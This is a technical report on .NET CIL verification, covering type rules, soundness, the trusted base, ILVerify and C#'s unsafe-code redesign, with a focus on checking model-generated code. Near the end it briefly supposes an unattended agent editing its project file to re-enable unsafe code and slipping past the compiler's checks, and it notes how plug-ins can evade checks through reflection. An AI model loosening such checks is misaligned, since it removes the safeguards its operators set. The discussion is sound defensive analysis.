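Gordon and colleagues' design requires a value type's constructor to set every field, but their verifier enforces this only if some field contains an object reference, where leftover bits would be dangerous. Otherwise, the verifier allows garbage in the fields, since any pattern of bits is a legal integer.

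Heap objects start with zeroed fields, so memory is safe from the beginning. But an object may also depend on work done in its constructor, the method that sets it up. Suppose the constructor of a host's class `Exporter` throws an exception unless the user has allowed exports. A plug-in could get a working exporter without permission by defining a subclass whose constructor never calls the original one.

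To prevent this, the verifier treats `this`, the reference to the new object, as uninitialised at the start of a constructor. Until the constructor has called a base-class constructor or another constructor of its own class, it may only load and store the object's fields. It cannot call other methods on the object or pass the object to other code, and it must make the constructor call before it returns. In Gordon and colleagues' verifier, `this` starts with a special type and takes on the class's ordinary type after the call.

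If the base constructor throws an exception, `this` remains uninitialised in the handler that catches it. The plug-in's constructor therefore cannot catch the exception and continue with the object.

### Delegates

A drawing program may want a plug-in to supply the method that runs when the user clicks a button. In the CLI it would use a delegate, an object that stores a method together with the object to call it on. Here a plug-in creates one:

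```
ldarg.0                                  // the plug-in object
ldftn instance void Plugin::OnClick()    // push the method's address
newobj instance void ClickHandler::.ctor(object, native int)
```

The constructor's second parameter is a `native int`. The ordinary assignability rules would let a program pass any integer there, and the host would jump to that address the next time the user clicked.

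The verifier therefore checks the sequence as a unit. A `newobj` that creates a delegate must directly follow an instruction that loads the address of a real method. The verifier compares the method's signature with the one the delegate type requires and checks that the method can run on the object on the stack. It also rejects any branch into the middle of the sequence, since a program could otherwise jump straight to `newobj` with a number it chose on the stack in place of the method's address.

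For virtual methods, the required sequence is `dup`, `ldvirtftn`, `newobj`. `dup` copies the object reference, `ldvirtftn` uses one copy to look up the method for the object's exact type, and `newobj` stores the other copy in the delegate. Without this requirement, a program could look up a method on an object of one subclass and attach it to an object of another.

### What remains for run time

The verifier does not have runtime values, so it cannot determine whether an index lies inside an array or whether a reference is null. It checks what it can, and the runtime checks the rest each time the instruction executes.

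| Operation | Settled by the verifier | Checked at run time | Exception on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an array element | the operand is an array of a suitable type and the index is an integer | the index is within bounds | `IndexOutOfRangeException` |
| Reading an object's field | the class has the field and the method may access it | the reference is not null | `NullReferenceException` |
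| Casting down, as from Object to String | the result counts as a String from here on | the object really is a String | `InvalidCastException` |
| Storing an object in an array | the value fits the array's type as the verifier knows it | the value fits the array's actual element type | `ArrayTypeMismatchException` |

Inserting a cast (the instruction `castclass String`) just before `ret` makes the verifier accept the method that is declared to return a String but might return an array. After the cast, the verifier records a String on the stack. If the flag is false, the value is an array, and the runtime throws an exception at the cast.

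Array indexing gives a simpler example. This method returns the fourth element of an array, counting from zero:

```
ldarg.0      // an int32 array
ldc.i4.3
ldelem.i4    // read the element
ret
```

The verifier checks that `ldelem.i4` receives an int32 array and an integer index, records the result's type as int32, and accepts the method. The method still throws an exception whenever a caller passes an array with only three elements.

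This counts as safe here because the program receives an exception instead of a value from outside the array. A C program that made the same mistake could read whatever data lay there.

The exception does not invalidate the verifier's analysis either, because a stack state describes the types on the stack only if execution reaches the instruction. When `ldelem.i4` throws, execution does not reach the `ret`, so the int32 recorded for it does not have to exist. Control passes to an exception handler instead, if there is one.

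All this depends on the run-time checks taking place. Verifiable code cannot use the CLI's `no.` prefix, which permits the runtime to skip them.

An exception can still leave an agent's job half done, and one thrown by a plug-in can crash the host unless the host catches it.

A static check could catch some of these failures before the program runs. Fähndrich and Leino propose separate types in C# or Java for references that may be null and references that may not, so that a checker can detect null errors at compile time. They report on an implementation for C#. The main difficulty is in constructors, where other code can reach an object before its non-null fields have been set. The CLI's verifier avoids this difficulty by allowing every reference to be null, but the runtime then has to check for null when the program uses one.

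## Valid, type-safe and verifiable code: what acceptance and rejection each prove

Ecma International distinguishes four nested sets of programs. The largest contains everything that the assembler's syntax permits. Valid code is a subset of that, type-safe code is a subset of valid code, and verifiable code is a subset of type-safe code. The verifier bans pointer arithmetic, even the harmless step from `scores[3]` to `scores[4]`, so a rejected method is not necessarily dangerous.

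### One method in four versions

This method creates an array of two integers and returns the second one, using pointer arithmetic:

```
ldc.i4.2
newarr int32     // a new array of two integers, both 0
ldc.i4.0
ldelema int32    // push a pointer to the first element
ldc.i4.4
add              // move the pointer on by 4 bytes
ldind.i4         // read the int32 it points to
ret
```

An int32 occupies four bytes, so every run reads the second element and returns 0. The method only reads an int32 from a place that holds one, but the `add` makes it unverifiable. Small changes move the method into each of the other sets.

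| Change to the method | Smallest set it belongs to | Result of running it |
|---|---|---|
| delete `ldc.i4.4` | permitted by the syntax | unspecified, since `add` has only one operand |
| replace `ldc.i4.4` with `ldc.i4 4000` | valid | reads whatever lies 4,000 bytes past the first element |
| none | type-safe | returns 0 |
| read the element with `ldc.i4.1` and `ldelem.i4`, without a pointer | verifiable | returns 0 |

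The version with 4000 is valid because `add` accepts a managed pointer and an integer, whatever the integer's value.

Safe code can also fail verification without any pointer arithmetic. Duffy (2005) gives an example in which class B overrides a method `f` inherited from class A. A method of B passes `this` to a helper, `Echo`, which returns its argument unchanged, and then calls A's original `f` on the result. The verifier allows a method to bypass an override only on its own `this`. Otherwise a plug-in could skip a check that a host's subclass had added by overriding a method. The object here is `this`, but the verifier doesn't analyze the body of `Echo`. It can establish only that `Echo` returns some B, so it rejects the method.

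### Why no check can be exact

Could a cleverer algorithm accept all the memory-safe programs and no others? Ecma International calls this "provably impossible", and the proof is short. Suppose a tool could decide for every program whether it is memory-safe. Take any verifiable program P and add a few instructions at the end that write to an arbitrary memory address. The extended program is memory-safe exactly if P never reaches its end. The tool would therefore also decide, for every P, whether P ever finishes. That is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve. (A real computer has finite memory, so in principle one could list all its states, but there are far too many for this to help.)

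Even a single program can be hard to check. Suppose a method searches for positive whole numbers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and $n > 2$, and corrupts memory if it finds any. The method is safe because no such numbers exist. This is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, and a checker would need the theorem to accept the method.

A checker that always gives an answer must therefore make mistakes, and its designers can only choose which kind. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a program that lacks the property it tests for, and *complete* if it never rejects a program that has it. Rejecting every program is enough to make a checker sound, and accepting every program is enough to make it complete.

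The CLI's designers chose a sound check over a complete one, which makes sense in a shared address space, where wrongly accepting code does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. Ecma International says the underlying type system can be mathematically proved sound, though the standard does not include a proof.

The standard's verification algorithm is only a minimum. An implementation may also accept other programs if it can show that they are memory-safe, so verifiers can differ in which safe programs they reject. Ecma International urges implementers to document where they accept more than the algorithm does.

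### What each verdict proves

If $V$ is the set of verifiable programs and $S$ the set of memory-safe ones, soundness means that $V \subseteq S$, and incompleteness means that some programs in $S$ are not in $V$. Three statements follow:

- If the verifier accepts a program, the program is memory-safe.
- If a program is not memory-safe, the verifier rejects it.
- If the verifier rejects a program, the program may or may not be memory-safe.

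A rejected program can still be safe, though people easily misread the last case to mean that it can't. In the worked examples above, the verifier rejects both adding 4 and adding 4000.

Acceptance covers memory safety but not correctness, so a method that adds up the wrong column of a spreadsheet can pass. It also depends on the file being valid, which the verification algorithm does not check. PEVerify, the checking tool for the older .NET Framework, therefore checks the metadata first, as Microsoft's *Peverify.exe (PEVerify tool)* explains. It applies several hundred rules to the metadata and by default goes on to the instructions only if it finds no errors. Acceptance also covers only the CIL that the verifier has examined, so a verified method can still break memory safety by calling a library routine that reads any address it receives.

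### What lies outside the verifiable subset

Most unverifiable operations exist to support languages like C or to improve speed. Each can be harmless in a particular program, but the verifier cannot prove this from types alone.

| Operation | Danger | Verifiable replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer arithmetic | the new pointer may lie outside the array or object | index the array |
| `jmp`, which abandons the current method and continues in another with the same arguments | an argument may by then point into the abandoned method's local variables | an ordinary call |
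| `localloc`, which reserves a block of memory on the thread's stack | the result is a raw pointer with no length attached, and the memory disappears when the method returns | an array on the heap |
| Local variables without the `localsinit` flag | leftover bytes may pass for a reference | set the flag |
| The `no.` prefix | the runtime may skip type, range or null checks | omit the prefix |
| Calls to native code | the routine is machine code, with no CIL to check | a library method that does the same job |

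The textbook chapter *Run-time Program Management* adds unions, which store values of different types in the same place, and most calls through function pointers.

Some of these exclusions are broader than safety requires. Subtracting one pointer from another only produces a number of bytes and doesn't access memory, but Ecma International excludes it from verifiable code along with all other pointer arithmetic.

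Unlike the rest of the list, a native call may look ordinary. The metadata gives the native routine a name and a signature, and the caller's CIL can match that signature exactly. Microsoft contrasts two C library routines. Calling `getpid` is harmless because it takes no arguments and returns a number, whereas `strlen` follows a raw pointer and reads until it finds a zero byte, wherever that is. The routines differ in their machine code, which the verifier never examines, so anyone who wants a guarantee for a whole program has to look for native declarations as well as verify the CIL.

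### How current C# compares with the 2012 rules

A model that writes C# can produce unverifiable code without anyone intending it. Microsoft's C# compiler comes with tests that compile small programs and record whether the resulting CIL should pass verification. According to these tests, several C# features compile to CIL that should fail.

The clearest case is `stackalloc`, which reserves an array on the stack. In the test file *CodeGen\CodeGenStackAllocInitializerTests.cs*, it compiles to `localloc`, and the expected result is a verification failure. That test uses raw pointers and `unsafe`. But C# also allows `stackalloc` outside `unsafe` code if the result goes into a `Span<T>`, a type that stores a length next to the pointer and checks every index. A program that does this is safe but still contains `localloc`.

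ILVerify, the current successor to PEVerify, also rejects some ordinary programs. NuGet's *dotnet-ilverify* describes it as a command-line tool that checks CIL against ECMA-335, and dates version 11.0.0 to November 2026. One program in *CodeGen\CodeGenTests.cs* takes a boxed structure out of an array and prints a number stored inside it. ILVerify reports a read-only address where it expected an ordinary one. Unboxing does produce a controlled-mutability pointer, but the 2012 text permits reading a field through such a pointer, so the tool appears to be stricter than the standard here. Some async iterators (methods that deliver a series of values while waiting for slow operations) also fail ILVerify, according to the index *3 instantiations of CompilationVerifier*.

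Conversely, code marked `unsafe` can pass verification. A method in *CodeGen\UnsafeTests.cs* belongs to a class marked `unsafe` and takes the address of a local variable, but never uses that address. The compiler reduces this to pushing the address and popping it again, which passes verification. So whether a project uses the `unsafe` keyword doesn't determine whether its assemblies are verifiable.

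Practice differs from the 2012 standard on methods that return managed pointers. C# now lets a property return a reference to a field, and in *CodeGen\CodeGenRefReturnTests.cs* the code that uses such a property compiles to a call returning `ref int`. The standard makes such calls unverifiable, but PEVerify has accepted pointer returns since .NET Framework 2.0 if the pointer comes from one of six instructions, including `call`.

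Duffy explains that Microsoft's C++ compiler needed the change. The C++ standard library returns references to elements inside its data structures, and a .NET version would otherwise have had to copy the elements or offer a different interface. Duffy also argues that the change left the standard intact, because another passage requires only that a pointer not outlast the location it refers to. The looser rule seems to preserve that requirement, since in Microsoft's *MSIL Verification Notes* PEVerify still rejects a method that returns a pointer to its own local variable.

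.NET's developers have also changed which code counts as valid. The 2012 text forbids an interface to contain a working instance method, but C# has allowed this since version 8, and the amendments in *ECMA-335 CLI 规范附录* permit it. A checker that followed the old text would reject such an assembly as invalid before checking any of its instructions.

"Verifiable" therefore means little without the name and version of the checker. Anyone who adopts newer, looser rules also needs a separate argument that they are sound, because a proof for the 2012 type system does not cover features added later.

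### Three policies for rejected code

The standard does not prescribe what should happen to a method that fails verification, so whoever operates the check has to choose a policy. An implementation may run such a method anyway, in which case safety becomes "a matter of trust, rather than mathematical proof", as Ecma International puts it.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 methods, of which 960 are verifiable, 30 are safe but unverifiable, and 10 are unsafe. A sound verifier accepts the 960 and rejects the other 40, without indicating which 10 of them are unsafe.

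| Policy for the 40 | Methods that run | Unsafe methods among them | Memory safety guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse them | 960 | 0 | yes |
| Send them back for rewriting | 960, plus every rewrite that passes | 0 | yes |
| Admit them on trust | 1,000 | 10 | no |

Refusing the 40 unverifiable methods blocks 30 harmless ones, or 3% of the 990 safe methods. Because a program usually needs all its methods, the number of programs that fail can depend more on how the unverifiable methods are distributed than on how many there are. Suppose the 1,000 methods form 50 programs of 20 methods each. If the rejected methods are scattered at random, the chance that a given program has none is about $0.96^{20} \approx 0.44$, so more than half the programs would fail. If the 40 methods instead fill two programs that do only low-level work, the other 48 pass.

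Sending rejected code back for revision suits generated code much better than code written by people, because a model can try again within seconds. The check adds little time. In Microsoft's sample output, PEVerify takes 320 milliseconds for one assembly. If 35 of the 40 rejected methods pass on the second attempt (again an invented number), 995 methods run and the guarantee still holds.

The main drawback of rewriting a method is that the new version may be slower and its tests have to run again. A rewrite can also turn a memory error into a different fault. If the model replaces the 4,000-byte offset from the earlier example with the array index 1,000, the method passes verification and then throws an exception every time it runs.

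Rewriting also makes soundness more important. A sound verifier never accepts an unsafe method, however often a model retries. But if the verifier has a hole, a loop that submits variations until one passes is an efficient way to find it, even if nobody intends that.

**Admitting code on trust** loses no methods, but a single unsafe method can overwrite memory that belongs to any other method in the process, so the 960 verified methods are no longer protected either. A human reviewer can reduce the risk. The verifier narrows the search, because 1 in 100 of the original methods is unsafe but 1 in 4 of the rejected ones is. If the reviewer reads the 40 rejected methods and catches 9 of the 10 unsafe ones, the remaining one is still enough to void the guarantee. Running the admitted methods in a separate process protects the rest of the program again, but makes communication between the two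 slower.

Whether the .NET Framework refused unverifiable code depended partly on how trusted the code was. Dwyer, who adapted Microsoft's verification library to check assemblies as a program loads them, recalls that the old Framework runtime verified an assembly if it had partial or low trust, for instance because it came from the web. Administrators could let trusted assemblies run unverified.

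When code fails verification, the obvious choice for an agent that runs its own code unattended is to rewrite it, and to refuse to run it once the attempts run out. A plug-in host should refuse to load the code and leave rewriting to the tool that produced it. Accepting such code on trust is defensible mainly for pull requests, where a colleague reads the code anyway.

C# projects already have something close to the rewriting policy at the level of source code. The project setting `AllowUnsafeBlocks` is off by default, so the compiler rejects the keyword `unsafe`. In the redesign Microsoft plans to preview in .NET 11, calls to library routines that read raw memory will also require the keyword. With the setting off, an agent that writes such a call will get a compile error and have to find another way, and a reviewer can check one project setting instead of every change. This works only for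 people who control compilation. A host that receives a compiled assembly does not have access to the project's settings and has to examine the bytecode.

### When the restriction is cheap and when it is dear

Microsoft gives two reasons for writing unsafe code: working with native code and, in some cases, improving performance. Most developers never enable it. A program that validates invoices, applies discounts or collects totals from spreadsheets has neither reason to use it, so restricting the program to verifiable code rules out almost nothing it needs. The most likely problem is a false rejection caused by the way the compiler translates some harmless feature. A small change to the source often fixes this. In the boxed structure example, copying the structure into a local variable first should be enough.

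Code that calls native libraries is at the other extreme. If a plug-in for a drawing program has to read a graphics tablet through the manufacturer's C library, rewriting the plug-in cannot remove the native call. The drawing program's developer can write a wrapper for plug-ins to call, but a person then has to vouch for the wrapper. Microsoft's redesign will formalise this step for C# by requiring programmers to mark each native declaration `safe` or `unsafe`. The mark `safe` records a person's judgement, which the compiler does not prove.

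High-performance code falls in between. An image filter that uses raw pointers to process millions of pixels avoids a bounds check on each one. A verifiable version has to rely on the JIT compiler to remove the checks it can prove unnecessary, and how much slower it runs depends on the loop. Microsoft's developers are removing unsafe code from .NET's own libraries, for example by replacing raw memory reads with ordinary conversion routines, and they expect most other projects could do the same.

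Verifiable code can also get the speed of unsafe code by calling a library. The method `String.CopyTo` runs six checks on its arguments and then copies the characters with a fast, unsafe routine. Generated code that calls `CopyTo` remains verifiable, but its safety depends on those six checks being correct.

The restriction affects C programs most. Ecma International notes that compiling C faithfully and efficiently requires the pointer version of `add`, so almost any C program that works through an array is outside the verifiable subset. To make such a program verifiable, a model must translate it into a language like C# rather than recompile it, replacing the pointers with arrays and indexes.

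## What the guarantee depends on: the runtime, the trusted libraries and whether the check is run at all

`String.CopyTo` protects its callers only if its six checks are correct, and verifying a caller does not show that they are. The checks are part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the verifier's guarantee to hold, including much of the other software underneath a verified method. Most of the trusted base is ordinary software written by people, some of it in C++, where memory errors are common.

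### What has to work for one verified method

The method in an earlier example loads an int32 array, pushes 3, executes `ldelem.i4` and returns the fourth element. The verifier accepts it after simulating these four instructions, but running it is safe only if several other programs also work correctly.

| Part of the trusted base | What it has to get right here |
|---|---|
| Class loader | give every array and object the layout that the metadata describes |
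| Verifier | apply the type rules without a mistake |
| JIT compiler | produce machine code that does what the CIL does, including the bounds check |
| Garbage collector | keep the array alive, and update the reference if the array moves |
| Core libraries | behave as their signatures promise, in every method that the program calls |

The JIT compiler compiles the method after the verifier has accepted it, and nothing checks the machine code it produces. The compiler removes array bounds checks that it judges unnecessary. If it wrongly concludes that an index is always smaller than the array's length, it leaves out the check, and a verified method can read past the end of the array.

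Who is affected depends on where the fault is. A fault in one library method affects only the programs that call it, while a fault in the garbage collector can corrupt any program. A hole in the verifier hardly matters when the code comes from an ordinary compiler, whose output rarely triggers it, but it matters a great deal to a plug-in host, because a hostile producer will look for it.

The compiler that produced the assembly is not in the trusted base. If it emits bad CIL, the verifier is there to catch it.

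### What people have proved, and about what

The standard itself contains no soundness proof for its type system. Such a proof usually works by comparing a running program with the verifier's stack states. Write $s \models T$ if every value in the machine state $s$ has the type that the verifier worked out for it at the current instruction. The proof then has to establish two facts:

1. The program's first state matches, so $s_0 \models T_0$.
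2. If $s \models T$ and the machine executes one instruction, then either the new state matches as well, $s' \models T'$, or the machine throws an exception and continues in a handler whose recorded state matches.

By induction, every state the program reaches matches the recorded types. The verifier has already checked that each instruction accepts the types recorded for it, so no instruction receives a value of the wrong type.

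The second fact is easy to show for `add`, which replaces two int32 values with one. It is much harder to show for `ret`, because returning from a method destroys its local variables, and a managed pointer to one of them might still exist.

In *Typing a Multi-Language Intermediate Code* (2001), Gordon and Syme, who had both worked on Microsoft's verifier, gave precise typing rules for a substantial fragment of CIL, including rules that stop a pointer into the stack from outliving its target. Their main theorem is that well-typed programs in the fragment never cause an untrapped error, meaning one that the runtime does not turn into an exception. They state that the theorem does not apply directly to Microsoft's product, which is larger than the fragment and was not derived from it. However, they had also written an executable specification of the full type checker, which served as a reference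 for testing the real one. This process exposed several security-critical bugs before release.

Klein's proof for Java goes further by covering verification algorithms that can run, as well as a set of typing rules. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every step. The proof applies to a representative subset of Java bytecode with classes, exceptions, object initialisation and arrays. But Java has no counterpart to the CLI's managed pointers, so the proof does not help with some of the hardest CIL rules.

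Neither proof covers a production JIT compiler or garbage collector. In the model behind such a proof, `ldelem.i4` checks its array index by definition, but on a real machine it does so only if the compiler emitted the right machine code. The proofs are good evidence that the design of load-time type checking is sound, but weaker evidence about any particular release of .NET.

### Faults in the trusted base

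Microsoft's security bulletin MS09-061, from October 2009, describes faults of the kind these proofs are meant to exclude. One let a program obtain a managed pointer to stack memory that was no longer in use, and then change whatever the runtime later stored there. The rule against returning a pointer to a local variable is meant to prevent this. Another let a program bypass a type-equality check and use an object of one type as an object of another. In both cases the program could then run arbitrary native code, although the runtime had treated its CIL as verifiable.

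The JIT compiler has failed too. The new compiler in .NET Framework 4.6 optimised some parameters incorrectly and so generated wrong machine code, as bulletin MS15-092 described in August 2015. A better verifier would not have helped, because the CIL it checks was correct.

It is hard to say how many such faults remain. *NET Conf 2026 Day 1* (Griffin, 2026), which relies on an AI transcription of the live stream, gives figures that Barry Dorrans presented at Microsoft's November conference. Reports to Microsoft's security response centre rose from 84 in 2025 to 2,622 in 2026, and published vulnerabilities rose from 12 to 97. The figures do not separate memory errors from other faults, so they don't measure how often verification fails. The number of reports per published vulnerability rose from 7 to 27, which suggests that many more people, or their tools, are now searching. A host that relies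 on verification has to install runtime updates promptly, because one hole in the trusted base exposes it to every plug-in at once.

### How a call can pass although the called method is unsafe

Some library methods are unsafe by design. `Marshal.ReadByte` takes a number and an offset, treats their sum as a memory address and returns the byte stored there. This method calls it:

```
ldarg.0        // a native int
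ldc.i4.0       // offset 0
call unsigned int8 Marshal::ReadByte(native int, int32)
ret
```

The verifier finds a native int and an int32 on the stack, as the signature requires. It pops both, pushes the result type and accepts the method. Yet a caller can now read memory at any address, which the verifier prevented earlier by rejecting the use of an integer as an `Account` reference.

Microsoft explains that the result depends on the address. Address zero causes an exception, and an address that the process has not mapped usually ends the process. The worst case is an address that belongs to something else in the process, such as another component's buffer, because `ReadByte` may then return a byte from it without reporting an error. The method cannot test for this because the runtime has no record of which memory the caller is entitled to read.

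The class `Unsafe` provides more routines of this kind. `Unsafe.As` returns an object under a different type without checking that the object has that type:

```
ldarg.0        // an Object
call !!0 Unsafe::As<string>(object)
ret
```

Here `!!0` stands for the type in angle brackets, so the verifier records the result's type as String and accepts a method that is declared to return one. If the object is an array, `castclass String` would throw an exception, but `Unsafe.As` lets the program continue and use the array as a string. `Unsafe.Add` moves a managed pointer by a chosen number of elements. Verifiable code may not do pointer arithmetic itself, but checkers that accept calls returning managed pointers let it call `Unsafe.Add` to do so.

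The verifier is working as designed in these examples. It checks one method at a time and assumes that each called method behaves as its signature declares. The body of `ReadByte` would fail verification because it reads memory through a raw pointer, but that would not change the result for the caller. In practice, nobody requires the core library to pass. Brown notes in *Beware of Fully Trusted Code*, a 2004 magazine column, that the .NET Framework's core library contained a request for the runtime to skip verification.

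Requiring every method a program calls, directly or indirectly, to be verifiable would not work, because a program that opens a file or draws on the screen eventually reaches native code. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the library methods at the boundary with unverifiable code check their arguments properly. `CopyTo` checks its arguments, while `ReadByte` relies on its caller to do so. Until now, programmers have distinguished such methods mainly by convention, and are expected to know that `Marshal` and `Unsafe` are dangerous. A host that loads plug-ins needs a rule it can enforce, such as an allow list of the methods plug-ins may call.

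A host can't rule out calls to `ReadByte` just by searching the CIL for them, because reflection lets a program find and call methods by name while it runs. A plug-in can build the name "ReadByte" from two pieces of text and pass the method's description to `MethodInfo.Invoke`. The CIL then contains an ordinary call to `Invoke`, and the name "ReadByte" may not appear anywhere in the file. Brown shows that fully trusted code could also use reflection to call private methods, so a host that wants to forbid particular methods has to restrict reflection too.

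Misusing some libraries can expose or corrupt data without breaking any type rule. To avoid creating a new array each time, a program can rent one from `ArrayPool` and return it afterwards. If the program keeps using the array after returning it, it may read or overwrite data that belongs to whichever component rented the array next. Microsoft classes this as use after free, a memory-safety violation, and admits that "we've made that mistake in our own code." A method with this bug still passes verification because the array is live and has the right type, so every access is type-safe. In a shared process, one plug-in can therefore read another's data even though every part of the trusted base works as specified.

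### Whether the check runs

All of this matters only if something runs the verifier. Ecma International's standard does not specify when "(if ever)" an implementation should run it, so a runtime that never verifies anything can still conform.

According to Brown, the .NET Framework normally verified code during JIT compilation, but an assembly could carry a request to skip verification. The runtime granted the request if the assembly had full trust, the highest level in the Framework's permission system. This was a large exception because, by default, everything installed on the local hard drive had full trust. Assemblies from the network did not, so the runtime refused their requests.

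A programmer could make the request without knowing it, because the C# compiler added it whenever someone compiled pointer code with the `/unsafe` switch, and Microsoft's C++ compiler for .NET added it by default.

One exempted assembly could undo the protection of all the others. The Framework divided a process into *application domains*, meant to isolate programs from each other without the overhead of separate processes. Brown pointed out that fully trusted code could use a raw pointer to search the process's entire address space, so domain boundaries did not restrict it. Web applications on Microsoft's server platform ran with full trust by default, and Brown doubted that many hosting companies would change this, because few developers knew how to write programs for partial trust.

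These defaults would have suited generated code badly. A program that an agent compiles and saves to the user's disk is a local assembly, and so is a model-written plug-in that the user installs. Both would have had full trust, so they could have skipped the check on request. The Framework's policy used a file's location to guess who had written it, which was reasonable in 2004, when most unfamiliar code arrived over the network.

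.NET Core, the cross-platform successor that became current .NET, dropped the check. According to Dwyer's documentation for *JitIlVerification*, its runtime loads invalid or unsafe CIL from any source. The JIT compiler may still reject a method whose stack is inconsistent, but only because it cannot translate the method. A method that treats an integer as an object reference may compile without an error.

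The .NET runtime that developers install today implements most of the CLI but does not verify the code it loads, so anyone who wants the check has to add it.

### ILVerify and JitIlVerification

Microsoft still maintains ILVerify, but as a tool separate from the runtime. It is available as a command-line program and as a library that other programs can include. The current version of both, 11.0.0, came out on the same day as .NET 11, and NuGet lists updates to the tool every month from April to November 2026.

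The library has few users, though. After May 2026, each release in the version 10 line had between 5,000 and 9,000 downloads, and each release in the version 9 line had fewer than 250. Version 10.0.8, from May, had 240,725, probably because an automated build system fetched it repeatedly. NuGet's *Microsoft.ILVerification 11.0.0* lists the best-known projects that use the library, including Microsoft's C# compiler, the X# compiler and IKVM, which converts Java bytecode to CIL. These three generate CIL and can use the verifier to find bugs in their own output. NuGet also lists two projects connected with multiplayer games, unitystation and RobustToolbox, the engine behind Space Station 14. RobustToolbox is the closest to the plug-in setting, because players' machines run code that they download from game servers.

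Whoever runs ILVerify has to give it every assembly that the program depends on, because it uses their metadata to check, for example, whether one class inherits from another. Its verdict therefore applies to the program together with those versions of its libraries. If the runtime later loads a version in which a class has a different parent, the verdict may no longer hold. A host also has to load exactly the file that it checked. If it verifies a plug-in when the user installs it but loads it a week later, another program may have replaced the file. The Framework's verifier did not have these problems, because it ran inside the process that was about to execute the code, with the libraries already in place.

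Dwyer wrote JitIlVerification to get that arrangement back. It combines Microsoft's verification library with the type information of the running program. A host uses Dwyer's `VerifiableAssemblyLoader` instead of the standard loader, and the check then proceeds as follows:

1. When the host loads an assembly, the library rewrites it with Cecil and puts guard instructions at the start of every method.
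2. The .NET runtime loads the rewritten assembly in the normal way.
3. The first time the program calls a method, the guard passes that method to the verification algorithm, which reads its CIL and looks up types in the running program.
4. If the method passes, it runs. If it fails, every attempt to call it throws an exception.

This restores the Framework's behaviour, including the risk that an unattended job stops halfway. Unlike the Framework's check, the guard is part of the method, so the JIT compiler has to translate the whole method, unverified, before the guard can run. The guard therefore can't prevent malformed CIL from triggering a fault in the JIT compiler. A host that calls ILVerify's library on the entire file before loading it avoids both problems, provided it can supply the dependencies.

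Dwyer's documentation promises that verified assemblies cannot "directly" cause memory unsafety. The qualification is necessary, since a verified plug-in can still call `Marshal.ReadByte`.

### Microsoft's redesign of "unsafe"

In May 2026, Microsoft announced a redesign of C#'s `unsafe` keyword that deals with these calls. Microsoft cited AI as one reason, noting that software production is growing faster than people can review it, and the announcement includes a section on code-generating agents.

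Under the old rules, the keyword only permits pointer syntax and does not tell callers anything. If a method's signature contains a pointer type such as `byte*`, callers need an unsafe context too, but `ReadByte` takes its address as an `IntPtr`, which counts as a plain number. Microsoft calls this "pointer smuggling". The following method therefore compiles today in a project that forbids unsafe code (`nint` is C#'s short name for `IntPtr`):

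```csharp
static byte Peek(nint address)
{
    return Marshal.ReadByte(address, 0);
}
```

Under the new rules, `unsafe` in a method's signature means callers must meet a condition the compiler cannot check. For `ReadByte`, the address and offset must lead to a byte the caller may read. A comment above the method should state the condition, and any call must be inside an `unsafe { }` block, so `Peek` no longer compiles.

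A programmer can put the call in an unsafe block and mark the enclosing method `unsafe`, which passes the condition on to its callers. Or the programmer can leave the method unmarked and ensure that the condition always holds, so that safe code can call it freely. `CopyTo` does this with its six checks. `Peek` can't, because no test inside it can show that an arbitrary number is a readable address.

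The compiler enforces the marks but doesn't check the reasoning behind them. If an agent puts the call in an unsafe block, adds no check and leaves `Peek` unmarked, the program still compiles. Microsoft concedes that an agent will sometimes miss a guard and the compiler won't report it. Reviewers can still use the marks to find the code they need to examine.

The strictest configuration turns on the new rules and leaves `AllowUnsafeBlocks` off, so the project cannot call methods marked `unsafe`. It also cannot declare native routines, even ones marked `safe`, because those declarations require the same setting. This closes a gap in CIL verification, which accepts a native call if the types match. An agent can still turn the setting on by editing the project file. Microsoft argues that this edit is easy to see in code review or in the project's history. That works for pull requests, but no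 one reviews an unattended agent's changes, so whoever runs it has to prevent it from editing the project file.

As of December 2026, few projects can rely on any of this. Microsoft's *Announcing .NET 11* (2026) does not list the new model among the release's main changes. According to Microsoft's *What's new in C# 15* (2026), memory safety is the only feature of the new language version still in preview. To use it, a project must select the preview language version and set the `updated-memory-safety-rules` flag. The production release is planned for .NET 12, and Microsoft's *Explore new features available in C# 15 preview* (2026) warns that the design may change before then. The rules also protect a project from a library method only if Microsoft has already marked that method, and in May Microsoft had only begun marking .NET's own libraries.

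### A rule for source code compared with a check on bytecode

The C# redesign and CIL verification are both meant to keep unsafe memory access out of ordinary programs, but they catch different things.

| | New C# rules, unsafe code off | CIL verification at load time |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | the source code of one project | the CIL and metadata of one assembly |
| Who has to apply it | whoever compiles the code | whoever loads the code |
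| Direct call to `Marshal.ReadByte` | error, once the library marks the method | accepted |
| The same call through reflection | accepted | accepted |
| Declaration of a native routine | error | accepted if the types match |
| CIL written by hand or by a faulty compiler | not examined | examined |
| `stackalloc` converted to a raw pointer that the program never follows | accepted | rejected |

The last row follows from a change in what counts as unsafe. In the preview, safe code may create pointers, and only reading or writing through them requires the `unsafe` keyword, since an unused pointer does no harm. As a result, more C# projects that never use `unsafe` will compile to CIL that ILVerify rejects. A team using both checks should expect some false alarms from ILVerify.

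The source rule is weaker where old and new code meet. If a project under the new rules uses a package compiled under the old ones, the compiler treats the package's methods as unsafe only if their signatures contain pointer types. A method that takes an address as an `IntPtr` is not treated as unsafe, because nothing in the old package distinguishes it from a method that takes a number. An agent that adds an outdated package to a project can thus bring back the gap that the redesign closes for `ReadByte`. A project that still uses the old rules ignores the new marks in any library it uses.

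Microsoft is considering badges on NuGet, its package repository, for packages that have adopted the model. The badges would help people choose packages from honest producers. A plug-in host cannot treat a badge as proof, though, because a producer who writes CIL by hand can also write whatever metadata the compiler would have added. The host has to examine the CIL instructions or require source code and compile it under its own settings.

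Compiling from source is a much more realistic option for generated code than for commercial plug-ins, because a model already produces source text, while plug-in makers often keep theirs secret. An agent's operator can compile that text with a fixed project file and an approved set of packages, then run ILVerify on the result to catch the compiler's mistakes. At present, this process would still let `Peek` through unless the operator used the preview and Microsoft had already marked `ReadByte`.

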